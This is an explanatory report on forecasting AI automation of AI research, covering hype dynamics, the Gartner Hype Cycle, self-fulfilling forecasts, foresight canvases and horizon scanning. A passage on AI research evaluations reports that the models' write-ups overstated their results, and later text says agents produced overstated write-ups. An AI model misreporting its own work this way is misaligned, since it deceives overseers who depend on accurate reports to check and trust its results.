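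Forecasters still have to decide how much to read into indirect evidence. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Until then, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. Now all of them think it likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. That is a big revision to base mainly on one evaluator's estimate for one company. Their milestone is also hard to check, because it is the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than the best human team without AI, and no company will have to make that choice. Still, they have named a year, 2027, which ends twelve months before the date in the running example.

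## How hype spreads expectations and changes what happens

Forecasts are easy to score when publishing them has no effect on the event, as with tomorrow's weather. Forecasts about technology are harder to score because investors, ministers and rival companies read and act on them. Researchers in the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, have examined these effects since the 1990s. They define expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities", a definition from Borup and colleagues (2006) that *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* quotes. An expectation in this sense doesn't need a date or a probability. These researchers care less about whether an expectation is accurate than about what people do because of it.

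### From promise to requirement

The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente laid out the core of the argument in 1993. Someone promises that a technology will do something valuable, and the promise attracts money, attention and allies. Backers then turn the promise into requirements, such as milestones for the developers. Competitors and governments see others acting on the promise and feel they have to respond. Together, these actions change what happens, whether or not the promise was sound.

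The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 seems to fit the first part of this argument. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) traces the excitement through company websites, statements by 17 prominent technology figures and New York Times articles up to August 2024. Companies presented a language model as a source of knowledge, journalists focused on its uncanny side and the competition between tech giants, and well-known figures spoke of apocalypse or salvation. But ChatGPT had 100 million users by February 2023. Investors may have put in money because so many people were using it, and a close reading of texts can't separate that effect from the effect of the promises.

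OpenAI's stated aim of building an AI researcher by March 2028 shows how a promise can become a requirement. A company that names a month has to assign staff and computing power to the goal, and outsiders can check whether it succeeds. In *Technology hypes*, Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon warn of "lock-ins", in which organisations that must deliver on bold claims find it hard to acknowledge uncomfortable knowledge. However, OpenAI may already have been planning for that date, in which case the announcement did not create the requirement.

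The pressure to respond is easiest to see among governments. According to a commentary on E-International Relations, Canada pledged $2.4 billion for AI, India $1.25 billion and Saudi Arabia $100 billion. The United Nations agency for industrial development told developing countries they "must prioritize" building their own AI industries. A finance minister who doubts AI's promise still has to consider what happens if neighbouring countries are right to believe in it. Some companies, however, play what researchers call a waiting game, holding off until others have found out whether a technology works.

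The claim that the future changes either way is almost true by definition in its weak form, because nobody can spend the same money on two technologies. The strong form, that a promise helps to bring about what it describes, often fails. Green hydrogen and carbon capture had many promises and a lot of public money behind them, but by 2024 both had fallen far short of forecasts. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people who underestimate a project's difficulties start things they would otherwise avoid, and then find the ingenuity to finish them. Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein checked this against 2,062 projects in 2016 and found that it held for only about a fifth. In the rest, unexpected benefits did not make up for unexpected costs. The projects were mostly public works, so software may do better, but the study is a good reason not to defend exaggeration as useful.

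### What counts as hype

Hype consists of publicly promoted expectations that go beyond the evidence and attract money or attention. Some scholars define it more narrowly. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) limits it to "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". Bareis defines hype as a social dynamic in which people stage and circulate an exaggerated and implausible story about something gaining value. In Bareis's account, the "hypers" who drive it are indifferent to the truth rather than lying, which matches the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of "bullshit".

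A definition that depends on the speaker's attitude to truth is hard to apply, because a published statement rarely shows whether its author cares if it is true. The 17 figures in Bareis' study include Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency exchange founder who went to prison for fraud, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks who warn about the dangers of AI. There is little reason to think that Hinton and Bengio don't care whether what they say is true.

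In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because image recognition would soon make them obsolete. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) points out that the American College of Radiology now describes staff shortages as the profession's biggest challenge. Hinton seems to have overlooked much of the job, since radiologists also interpret ambiguous results, plan treatment and take legal responsibility. Even an honest forecasting mistake like this can feed hype if companies repeat it to sell software.

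A speculative bubble is a rise in the price of an asset far above its value, usually followed by a crash. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* gives the example of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which rose fivefold between 1995 and March 2000, then lost 78% of its value by late 2002. Hype helped push up those prices, but it can also fade without a crash or settle down as evidence comes in. A management fashion is a passing belief that some technique, such as the Six Sigma quality programme, is the best current practice. Managers can follow only a few fashions at once, whereas analysts track hundreds of hyped technologies.

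There are several ways to classify hype. *Can't stop the hype* (Kotliar, 2025) distinguishes five types of AI hype, under the acronym STATE, and offers six heuristics for identifying and exploring it. Kotliar starts from the premise that much of what people know about AI "revolutions" comes from sensational media and advertising, so researchers need to find out what happens on the ground while taking the influence of hype seriously. The commentary on E-International Relations sorts hype by content into "bloom" (better public services), "boom" (economic growth), "gloom" (disinformation and an arms race) and "doom" (human extinction). The expectation that AI will do most AI research by the end of 2028 could be either "boom" or "doom", depending on who promotes it.

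Researchers disagree about how far journalists spread hype. Bareis describes a media frenzy that carried the claims of powerful people to the public. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), a content analysis of three leading US dailies, found a mostly cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Both findings could be right, since newspapers can write cautiously about AI and still cover it prominently.

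### Professional hype and the Hype Cycle

*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026) distinguishes "hype in the wild" from "tamed hype". Wild hype consists of bold claims by charismatic entrepreneurs whom nobody holds to account. Tamed hype passes through industry analysts, who question the claims, rank the companies and sort them into categories. Since the dotcom crash, a trade of specialist advisers has grown up to coach start-ups on how to brief these analysts. They advise them to avoid phrases like "game changer" and "we have no competitors".

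Start-ups shape their claims to fit analysts' categories, and a claim that passes the analysts' review may be better worded but no more accurate. Pollock and Williams think analysts can still judge in advance which promises are more plausible. They concede that nobody has yet shown how far hype vetted by analysts changes companies' decisions.

The most famous tool of this trade is the Hype Cycle chart. Jackie Fenn drew it in 1995, during her first year at the research and advisory firm Gartner. It plots expectations against time, and a technology moves through five phases:

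| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Innovation Trigger | A breakthrough or launch attracts attention |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | Enthusiasm exceeds what the technology can do |
| Trough of Disillusionment | Early projects disappoint and interest falls |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Users learn what works and the technology improves |
| Plateau of Productivity | The benefits are widely recognised |

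Fenn's chart combines a bell curve of excitement on the left with an S-curve of performance on the right, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. She first meant it as a warning to buyers. Gartner later also used it to advise them on when to buy. A company comfortable with risk might buy early, while a cautious one might wait until after the trough.

Each technology is a dot on Gartner's chart, and an analyst is responsible for each dot. The analyst looks at financial forecasts, vendor briefings, conversations with clients, press coverage and Google Trends, then makes what one of them described as a "judgment call". Colleagues argue over the placement, and on some charts as many as 400 people have a say. One analyst said that they never move a dot backwards because that would mean admitting a mistake, but Gartner moved edge AI, which runs on local devices, forward in 2023 and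 back in 2024. The analysts also failed to flag the importance of the smartphone, and they now use that failure as a warning to new recruits.

The chart's advice depends on the strong assumptions that technologies share a common path and that most of those in the trough climb out again. Otherwise, waiting in the trough would be a poor plan. The chart also uses one vertical axis for two different things, showing how excited people are on the left and how well the technology works on the right.

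### Whether technologies follow the curve

Bareis and colleagues write that the Hype Cycle lacks empirical validation, and cite the science and technology scholar Arie Rip, who called it a "folk theory". Existing tests give it little support. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for the cycle in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies between the reports and the model. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity in 2013 and found that their patterns of hype differed greatly. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough never recover.

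Gartner's charts are a poor source for testing the hype cycle model. Analysts now remove a technology after three years at most to make room for new ones, so one that disappears may have failed, matured or reached the three-year limit. Counts of newspaper articles, citations or patents are more independent, but they measure attention and are weak evidence of whether a technology works.

Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of its Hype Cycle in 2023 and in the trough in 2025. Yet during 2025 the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose almost fivefold. Many companies were disappointed with their own AI projects while spending on AI grew, so a manager who read the trough as a sign that the technology had stalled would have been wrong.

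### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can affect the events they describe, which is known as reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues explain that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent and signal to regulators that a matter is urgent, while pessimistic ones can reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. By 1994 the US Semiconductor Industry Association was using it as the baseline for a shared roadmap, and companies planned their research around it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that did not keep up with it would fall behind its rivals.

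Forecasts can also help to prevent what they describe. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If developers do slow down, partly because forecasts like this one alarmed them, the forecast will seem to have been too early. Nobody will be able to tell whether it was wrong from the start or became wrong because developers reacted to it.

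We can't tell from a forecast's accuracy how it affected the outcome. Let p be the published probability in the running example, and let R(p) be the actual probability after people have read p and reacted to it. A forecaster who allows for the reaction needs to find a p for which p = R(p). In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a number exists under fairly general conditions, chiefly that a small change in the forecast doesn't cause a sudden jump in people's reaction.

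Let R(p) be the probability that a technology arrives by a given date after a forecast of p is published. If publicity attracts investment, so that R(p) = 0.18 + 0.4p, the right forecast is 30%, because 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.30. If publicity alarms regulators instead, so that R(p) = 0.45 − 0.5p, the right forecast is also 30%, because 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. The forecaster is equally accurate in both cases, but publishing a higher figure speeds the technology up in the first case and slows it down in the second.

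Stating conditions in advance, such as the running example's condition that developers don't agree to slow down, solves part of the problem, but it excludes the cases where forecasts may have had the most influence. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so several forecasts that agree may all contain the same mistake.

### When high expectations are warranted

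Many people who write about hype assume that AI is overhyped. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, interviewed three members of a group that studies hype. One, the sociologist Andreu Belsunces, said that "we know" AI is incapable of delivering the profit it promises. Another, the journalist Marché Arends, named the idea that artificial general intelligence is real as one of the most harmful narratives. In LSE's *Should you believe the AI hype?* (2026), three academics argue that public discussion has gone beyond what the technology warrants. These claims are also expectations, and none comes with a date or a probability.

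Recent results have gone against sceptics of AI's capabilities. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around unfamiliar puzzles so that systems could not solve them from memory. When the second version appeared in spring 2025, the best systems scored in the low single digits. By 20 February 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70%. Even if developers trained their models for the test, that can't explain OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, since there was no known answer to train on.

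Scepticism about AI's profits or its effect on jobs is separate from scepticism about its technical progress. The internet transformed commerce, as its promoters said in 1999 that it would, but people who bought Nasdaq shares in March 2000 still lost most of their money. AI can read scans well while hospitals are short of radiologists. Rapid improvement in AI therefore doesn't show that an AI company is worth its share price, and a fall in the share price wouldn't show that progress had stopped.

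Critics have a stronger case when they object to how people word their promises. *Russell's Teapot*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, accuses the heads of AI companies of flooding the public with unfalsifiable predictions. Some of their predictions do fit this description. Early in 2026 Elon Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. The date is clear, but there is no agreed test for whether AI is smarter than any human. By contrast, Demis Hassabis' remark about a Millennium Prize Problem was easy to check and turned out to be nearly right.

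Dismissing AI as hype can also win attention and allies. In *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, the academic blogger profbachman describes frequent calls to resist AI hype in circles where there is little of it. Someone who thinks the running example is hype could state their doubt in the same five-part form and give the predicted outcome a probability of, say, 3%. The research funder could then ask both sides what evidence would change their minds before it has to choose in early 2027.

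## Foresight canvases

A foresight canvas is a one-page chart that a group fills in together, usually with sticky notes on a wall or an online whiteboard. Each field is for a particular kind of information, so an empty field shows what the group hasn't supplied. The fixed fields also make claims easier to compare. When the research funder asks believers and doubters what evidence would change their minds, they may answer with documents that are hard to compare, such as a benchmark chart and an essay about bottlenecks. With a canvas, both sides state their claims in the same fields.

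Like a canvas, a checklist has fixed fields, but each item stands alone, whereas notes on a canvas have positions and links. A report can describe links, but its author can skip a question without readers noticing. A finished roadmap is a plan with goals, milestones and actions. *Agile Roadmapping* (O'Sullivan, Phaal and Featherston, 2021) separates four things people tend to mix up: the canvas, the evidence on it, the process of gathering that evidence, and the plan an organisation writes afterwards. A group can fill in a canvas well and then decide it doesn't know enough to write a plan.

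Several canvases copy the Business Model Canvas, which the business theorists Alexander Osterwalder and Yves Pigneur published in 2010. It divides a page into nine blocks, such as "key partners" and "revenue streams". According to *Discussing Ethical Impacts in Research and Innovation*, a paper that adapts the format to ethics, American universities widely use the original canvas to teach start-up teams, who update their canvases as their businesses change.

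### The roadmapping canvas

The roadmapping canvas suits expectations about technology because it has a time axis, which runs left to right from the past through the short, medium and long term. Three layers run across the chart.

| Layer | Question | What goes there |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why? | Trends and drivers that give people a reason to want the technology |
| Delivery | What? | Products, services or systems that someone has to build |
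| Resources | How? | Science, skills, money, partnerships and facilities |

A typical path runs from a proof of concept at the bottom left, through working systems in the middle, to a goal at the top right. A facilitator can split any layer into finer ones. For AI research, they could use Epoch AI's list, which breaks the work of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI describes the list as a first attempt and used its own judgement to rate each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

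In a workshop, people write events, barriers and opportunities on notes and place them on the chart. They draw an arrow wherever one note depends on another. The facilitators look for clusters and remove duplicates, and then everyone votes with coloured stickers on what matters most. Small groups study the notes with the most votes in detail and add what they learn to the main chart. They can also draw a measured trend across it, such as METR's time horizon, and check whether known events line up with bends in the curve.

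A first version often takes a day, and later rounds can take weeks or months. Organisers usually need several rounds because a good map requires the right experts, and they can't tell who those are until they have drawn a map.

The colour of each note shows its author's group, such as engineers or officials. A second mark shows how confident the author is and, separately, how much they know about the subject, because an engineer may be certain that a new law will fail without knowing anything about the legislature.

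### Patterns that expose a weak expectation

O'Sullivan and colleagues argue that the distribution of notes can show where evidence is thin. Five patterns matter most for testing an expectation.

| Pattern | What may be wrong | What the group does next |
|---|---|---|
| An empty region | Nobody present works on this, or nobody anywhere knows | Look for someone who does, or commission research before the next round |
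| A cluster from one group only | The notes may reflect that group's priorities rather than its knowledge | Ask the other groups whether they agree, and invite more people if they don't |
| High confidence with low expertise | The claim may be popular but unchecked | Bring in a specialist, and give the note no weight until then |
| One note on which many others depend | A single failure could upset much of the path | Study this note first, with experts from each area it links to |
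| A long link with no notes in between | The group has skipped steps | Add the steps and look for a barrier at each one |

The patterns are reasons to look more closely, and some turn out to be harmless. In the first phase, people scan for opportunities, so they put most notes at the far right of the top layer and leave the rest nearly bare. The middle should fill up later, when they map the path. A cluster of notes from one group may also be correct, because the people who build a system sometimes know things that nobody else does.

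There is rarely enough money to follow up every pattern. O'Sullivan and colleagues advise narrowing the scope if necessary, so that the critical parts still get proper study. They suggest stopping when another round no longer changes the key events or paths, or when the extra detail exceeds what the users need. The first rule works poorly if the same people attend every round, since they may have run out of ideas. O'Sullivan and colleagues call their principles preliminary and say others should test them in practice.

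### The running example on the canvas

Suppose the funder invites twelve people, including engineers from AI companies, academic researchers, outside evaluators and officials. After an hour, their canvas for the running example might look like this.

| | By the end of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developers compete to speed up their research | The funder chooses between fellowships and oversight tools | AI systems run the experiments that use over half of a developer's research computing power, and no person approves them |
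| Delivery | Coding agents that work under human direction | | |
| Resources | Models that write code, speed up programs and choose experiments for a set task | Models that pick worthwhile questions and finish projects | Enough computing power for all the experiments |

Most of the notes would probably be about coding, where the evidence is strongest. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, traces the time horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, a 1,440-fold increase. It concludes that AI can already automate a major component of AI research and development. Anthropic benefits from that conclusion, but the measurements come from METR.

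AI also helps people improve a program when there is a clear measure of success. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. It is also weak evidence about undirected research, because a person worked alongside the AI throughout.

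The best evidence for the expectation concerns the next step, choosing experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent carried out its instructions. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Many sceptics had assumed that AI would learn this kind of judgement last. But people chose the eight tasks, and the running example also requires AI to do well on problems that nobody has defined so clearly.

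Deciding which research is worth doing seems harder for AI. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair. The best AI model agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Random guessing would do that well about one time in 25, so the model probably has some judgement, but not much. An AI model wrote the proposals, so the test doesn't measure how well models choose among human researchers' ideas.

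Inventing a new method is harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could match a training technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. These results are early and cover only one human method, and a different one might have been easier to match.

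Two agents also did badly when researchers gave them whole projects. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, received the central question of an unpublished conference paper, six days, and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The researchers who wrote the paper then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference, giving one agent 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Both agents had read the literature and run hundreds of experiments without help, each spending less than half its budget, but they kept pursuing unpromising ideas. Their automated reviewers raised many of the same complaints as the human ones, and the agents largely failed to address them.

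This covers only two projects, and the graders may not have been neutral because they had already answered the same questions themselves. Still, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a fair point about the more encouraging results, which is that most benchmarks of AI research, like METR's time-horizon tasks, are narrow and easy to score.

#### Where the evidence conflicts

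*TasteVal* and the two failed projects seem to give conflicting evidence about whether AI has good research judgement. This may be because Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, or because choosing the next experiment in a set task is easier than deciding when to abandon a week's work. The group could find out by having someone repeat the whole-project test with the newer model. Until then, it should put both results on the canvas and link them to a note stating the open question.

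The companies also report different effects on their own progress. METR attributed most of Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up to AI. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the model card (the published description) of DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds for AI-driven research as "not reached". FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30%. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

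These reports don't necessarily contradict each other. Anthropic and DeepMind are different companies, and METR used benchmark scores while DeepMind used its own internal index. The companies' figures for human involvement aren't comparable either. Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its research and development work under high-level supervision in August, while DeepMind's 88% is a share of code changes. Averaging the two would be meaningless. It would be better to ask both companies for the same measure in the next round, such as the share of research computing power that goes to experiments no person has approved. The running example is about that share, and neither company's figure measures it.

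#### The long link

People who expect the goal at the top right to be met will probably draw an arrow to it from the note at the bottom left about models that choose experiments. The arrow crosses the delivery layer, which is empty for 2027 and 2028. Nobody has said what system a developer would build, or how they would come to trust it with most of their computing power.

In the missing steps, a developer might let agents run small experiments within a fixed budget without asking anyone. People would check a sample of the results, and if it looked good, the developer would raise the budget. It would repeat this until the agents controlled more than half of its research computing power. If they controlled 2% at the start of 2027, their share would have to double about every five months to pass 50% by the end of 2028. The 2% is only an illustration, but the group can now watch for a series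 of steps instead of one big jump.

Each of these steps depends on reliable checking. If a developer can't tell good results from bad ones, the sampling fails and the budget stays small. The agents in Epoch AI's test produced overstated write-ups, so checking may not be easy. Checking would therefore have the most arrows on the revised canvas, and the group should study it first, with help from evaluators and research managers.

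Funding better oversight tools could also make the expectation more likely to come true, because developers might hand over work sooner if they had them. The group may not have considered this when it treated the funder's choice as a response to events.

If engineers from AI companies write nearly all the notes about coding, the facilitator would ask the academics and evaluators whether they see the same gains. An official might write, with high confidence, that no company will ever let AI run experiments without approval. That is a claim about how research managers behave, so the group should ask some research managers before relying on it.

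### Three other formats

The *Emerging Technology Analysis Canvas* helps a group assess one technology on a single page. Inspired by the Business Model Canvas, it arranges questions about the technology so that the answers form a logical narrative. Its makers suggest it for teaching, discussion and brainstorming. It would suit a group that can't yet agree on what an AI research agent is. But since it covers one technology, the funder would need a second page for the tools that check agents' work, and would still have to connect the two.

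To make a futures wheel, a group assumes that the change has happened and works out its consequences. The group writes the change in the middle of a page, puts its direct consequences in a ring around it, and adds the consequences of those in further rings. In the strictest version, a consequence goes on the wheel only if everyone finds it plausible. If the change is "AI systems run most AI research", the first ring might include "developers hire fewer junior researchers", the second "fewer people gain the experience to check AI's work", and the third "developers rely on AI to check AI". This chain gives the funder a reason to keep some fellowships even if the expectation is right, but it doesn't test the expectation.

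Future Ripples is a half-day version of the futures wheel for product and research teams. Epp, Moesgen and colleagues designed it for groups of four to six (*Reinventing the Wheel*, 2022). Beforehand, each person finds at least three trends or early signs of change and describes each on a card. The group then agrees on a "What if...?" question, which the paper compares to a pebble thrown into water.

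Each participant spends about ten minutes alone writing down consequences, presents the best two or three, and agrees with the group on where to place them. They repeat this for each ring, usually three times. They also tag each note as social, technological, economic, environmental, political, legal or ethical, and look for neglected categories in later rounds. Finally, they vote for the best and worst consequences, place these on a grid of likelihood and impact, and decide what to do about them.

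In a Three Horizons exercise, a group considers what is on its way out by drawing three overlapping curves. The first shows the present way of doing things, which fades, and the third shows a different way, which exists now only in small pockets but later becomes normal. The second shows the innovations that compete in between. In the running example, the first curve is a person choosing each experiment, and the third is a person setting aims and auditing the results. The group then decides whether today's AI agents are leading to the new arrangement or just making the old one more productive. METR's finding that Anthropic's models still work largely as assistants suggests the latter, at least so far. Because the method doesn't require dates, it is weak at testing a claim about the end of 2028.

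### Evidence that canvases help

Studies of canvases mostly measure what participants thought of them. The Ethics Canvas has nine blocks, in which a team considers the people a technology affects, how it could affect them, product failures and misuse of resources, and how to address these issues. Its designers tested versions with over 260 students, then ran a pilot with 109 students who were designing new software. The students attended a one-hour lecture and spent about an hour filling in the canvas online in groups of three or four.

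Only 31 of the 109 students answered the questionnaire afterwards. Of these, 84% agreed that the exercise had improved their understanding of their project's ethical impacts, and 48% said it would affect their technology's design. According to the paper, the keenest students may have been the ones who replied. The 84% amounts to about 26 students, or 24% of the class, and the share would be 95% if everyone who didn't reply had also agreed. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether most of the class found the canvas useful. It also had no comparison group, so an hour of ordinary discussion might have worked as well.

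The evidence for Future Ripples comes from four workshops that Epp and colleagues held while developing the method. They were the only participants in the first and third. Two outside designers joined the second, and three materials scientists joined one of the authors in the fourth. The scientists wanted ideas for a funding proposal on smart textiles. The exercise led them to see that a garment with a memory could reveal its first owner's private information to a later wearer, a problem they might otherwise have missed. One participant said the tags were useful because the team normally never thinks about legal matters. Epp and colleagues acknowledge that other people need to test the method.

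*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of structured and unstructured work. Teams listed the benefits and risks of a chatbot companion and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Some used a futures wheel, some used an empathy map (a chart of what a particular person sees, hears, thinks and feels), and some used a blank page. The researchers report a clear advantage for the two structured formats and dropped the blank page from later workshops. But they compared only six teams, two per format, so one talkative team could have made a format look good.

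### AI assistance in brainstorming

Govers and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI helps such teams. They first ran five workshops with 28 people to design an assistant that used GPT-4.1. Early versions offered unrequested ideas every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive and patronising. The final version responded only when asked, and could give hints, group similar notes and find real incidents related to a risk.

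The researchers then compared teams with and without this assistant in ten workshops with 54 new participants. Six workshops dealt with the chatbot companion and four with a medical AI that helps allocate donor kidneys. Five raters with experience in law or AI engineering scored each idea.

| | Chatbot with AI help | Chatbot without | Kidney system with AI help | Kidney system without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
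| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Remedies listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Plausibility of risks (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI help produced 48% more ideas, and raters scored those ideas higher on most measures but not on uniqueness or novelty. For the kidney system, the quality of the ideas hardly differed, except that teams with AI help identified more unusual risks and more effective remedies. The paper reports that AI help led to 22% more ideas for the kidney system, but the counts it lists come to 41% more.

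Each combination of product, format and AI use had only one team. The researchers' statistical model includes format and AI use but not the team, so it can't separate the effect of the assistant from that of a livelier group. The researchers think the difference between the two products arose because teams need some expertise to build on AI's suggestions, but another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 knew less about kidney allocation than current models do.

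Their observations of how people used the assistant are more convincing. Teams mostly ignored it until they ran out of ideas or time, and the AI wrote fewer than a quarter of the final ideas. They liked its help with sorting notes. One participant noticed that the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short. People's ideas were more often about slow, system-wide effects, while the AI's were mostly about what the model might do wrong. Govers and colleagues advise using AI sparingly at the start and more towards the end.

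*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that advice. In the study, teams used a futures wheel to explore the risks of AI companions. Some teams started with a list of risks generated by a simulated network of AI agents, and others with a list written by human practitioners. The teams with the AI's list found more second- and third-order risks, and covered a wider range of social, economic and environmental harms. So AI can apparently help with system-wide effects at the start, if many simulated agents prepare the list in advance. However, no team started without a list, and a longer list of third-order risks isn't necessarily better, because people can't easily check them.

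### When a full page looks too certain

A common objection to canvases is that a full page makes an expectation look better supported than it is. Every note is about the same size, whether it records a randomised experiment or a guess, and a chart full of arrows looks like a plan. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that science and technology roadmaps rarely include anything about the limits of their evidence. An official who sees only the final chart can't tell which parts the group argued over and which it filled in quickly.

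The design of a canvas can make this worse. Epp and colleagues dropped the image of a wheel partly because it made people feel they had to complete the rings. The Ethics Canvas designers wanted users to be able to fill in each block without consulting any external source, which keeps the workshop short but lets teams skip research. In Govers and colleagues' study, members of the AI-assisted chatbot teams rated their confidence in assessing risks at 3.80 out of 5, against 3.03 for the other chatbot teams. Their ideas did score higher, so some of that confidence may be justified, but some may come from having a fuller page.

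The objection is a good reason to change how groups use canvases, but not to abandon them, because gaps can be even harder to see in a written report. Each note should carry a source and a date, or the words "our guess". The group should leave a region blank when it has nothing to put there, and keep it blank in the version sent to the funder, so that later readers can see where the group lacked information.

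It also helps to write down a probability before and after each round. In the running example, four independent steps at 80% each gave 41%. If the group discovers a fifth step while working on the long link and gives it 80% too, the canvas becomes more detailed, but the estimate should fall to 33%. If the estimate rises instead, the group should ask what new evidence it found, because discovering another required step isn't a reason for more confidence.

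## Horizon scanning

People filling in a canvas can only write down what they know or think to look up. Horizon scanning can bring in things that none of them had heard of. Before choosing between fellowships and oversight tools, the research funder might commission a scan to learn how AI developers are changing the way they run experiments.

### Signals and noise

A signal is a specific observed event or finding that may point to a wider change. "A developer has let its agents spend part of its computing budget without approval" would be a signal if someone had observed it, but "AI agents are getting better at research" is too vague. A weak signal is an early and ambiguous one. The management theorist Igor Ansoff brought the idea into business strategy in a 1975 article, arguing that companies that wait for clear information may have too little time to react. He wanted them to respond in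 stages, with small steps at first and bigger commitments as the information became clearer.

Noise is the rest of what a scanner picks up, events that look as if they might lead to a larger change but don't. Noise and weak signals look much the same at first. A company's announcement that its AI agents will run a laboratory could mark the start of a new practice or of a pilot that the company quietly drops after six months.

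Weak signals are hard to define. Zable and Verhulst (2026), in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, describe them as early, often ambiguous indicators of structural change whose wider implications people don't yet fully understand. This definition is so broad that it would be hard to show that a scanner had chosen wrongly. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, use a much stricter definition for research topics: few papers mention the topic at first, its share of papers then climbs, and its share in the final year is at least 1.2 times its previous peak. Anyone can check whether a topic meets these criteria, but only once the signal is no longer weak.

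Scanning also differs from monitoring, which follows a measure that someone has already chosen. An analyst who updates METR's time-horizon chart whenever a new model comes out is monitoring a known trend. They will soon notice if the trend bends, but the chart won't show that a developer has changed who approves experiments.

*Trouble on the horizon*, a paper by invasive species researchers, argues that many studies in their field also use the term "horizon scanning" for environmental scanning, which gathers information about the near term. Experts who list the alien species likely to arrive next are doing environmental scanning, whereas horizon scanners would look for political, economic or technological changes that could alter how invasions happen. The paper also does not count surveys that just ask stakeholders to name hot topics as horizon scanning, which would rule out a list of "AI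 trends to watch" compiled by polling experts.

### How a scan works

A scan usually has eight steps: scope, sources, collection, filtering, clustering, scoring, interpretation and hand-over. Scanners have no standard guidance for reporting their methods, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out for health technology, so readers may struggle to tell how an item got onto the final list. Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about their methods in *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, which makes their scan a good worked example.

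The scope of a scan sets its subject, its period and who will use the results. The South African panel of 14 professionals looked for issues that were new or about to intensify sharply, and that were likely to matter to conservation within five to ten years. For the funder, "AI" would be far too broad a subject, but "Who or what decides which experiments run at the leading AI developers, up to the end of 2028" is narrow enough to search for.

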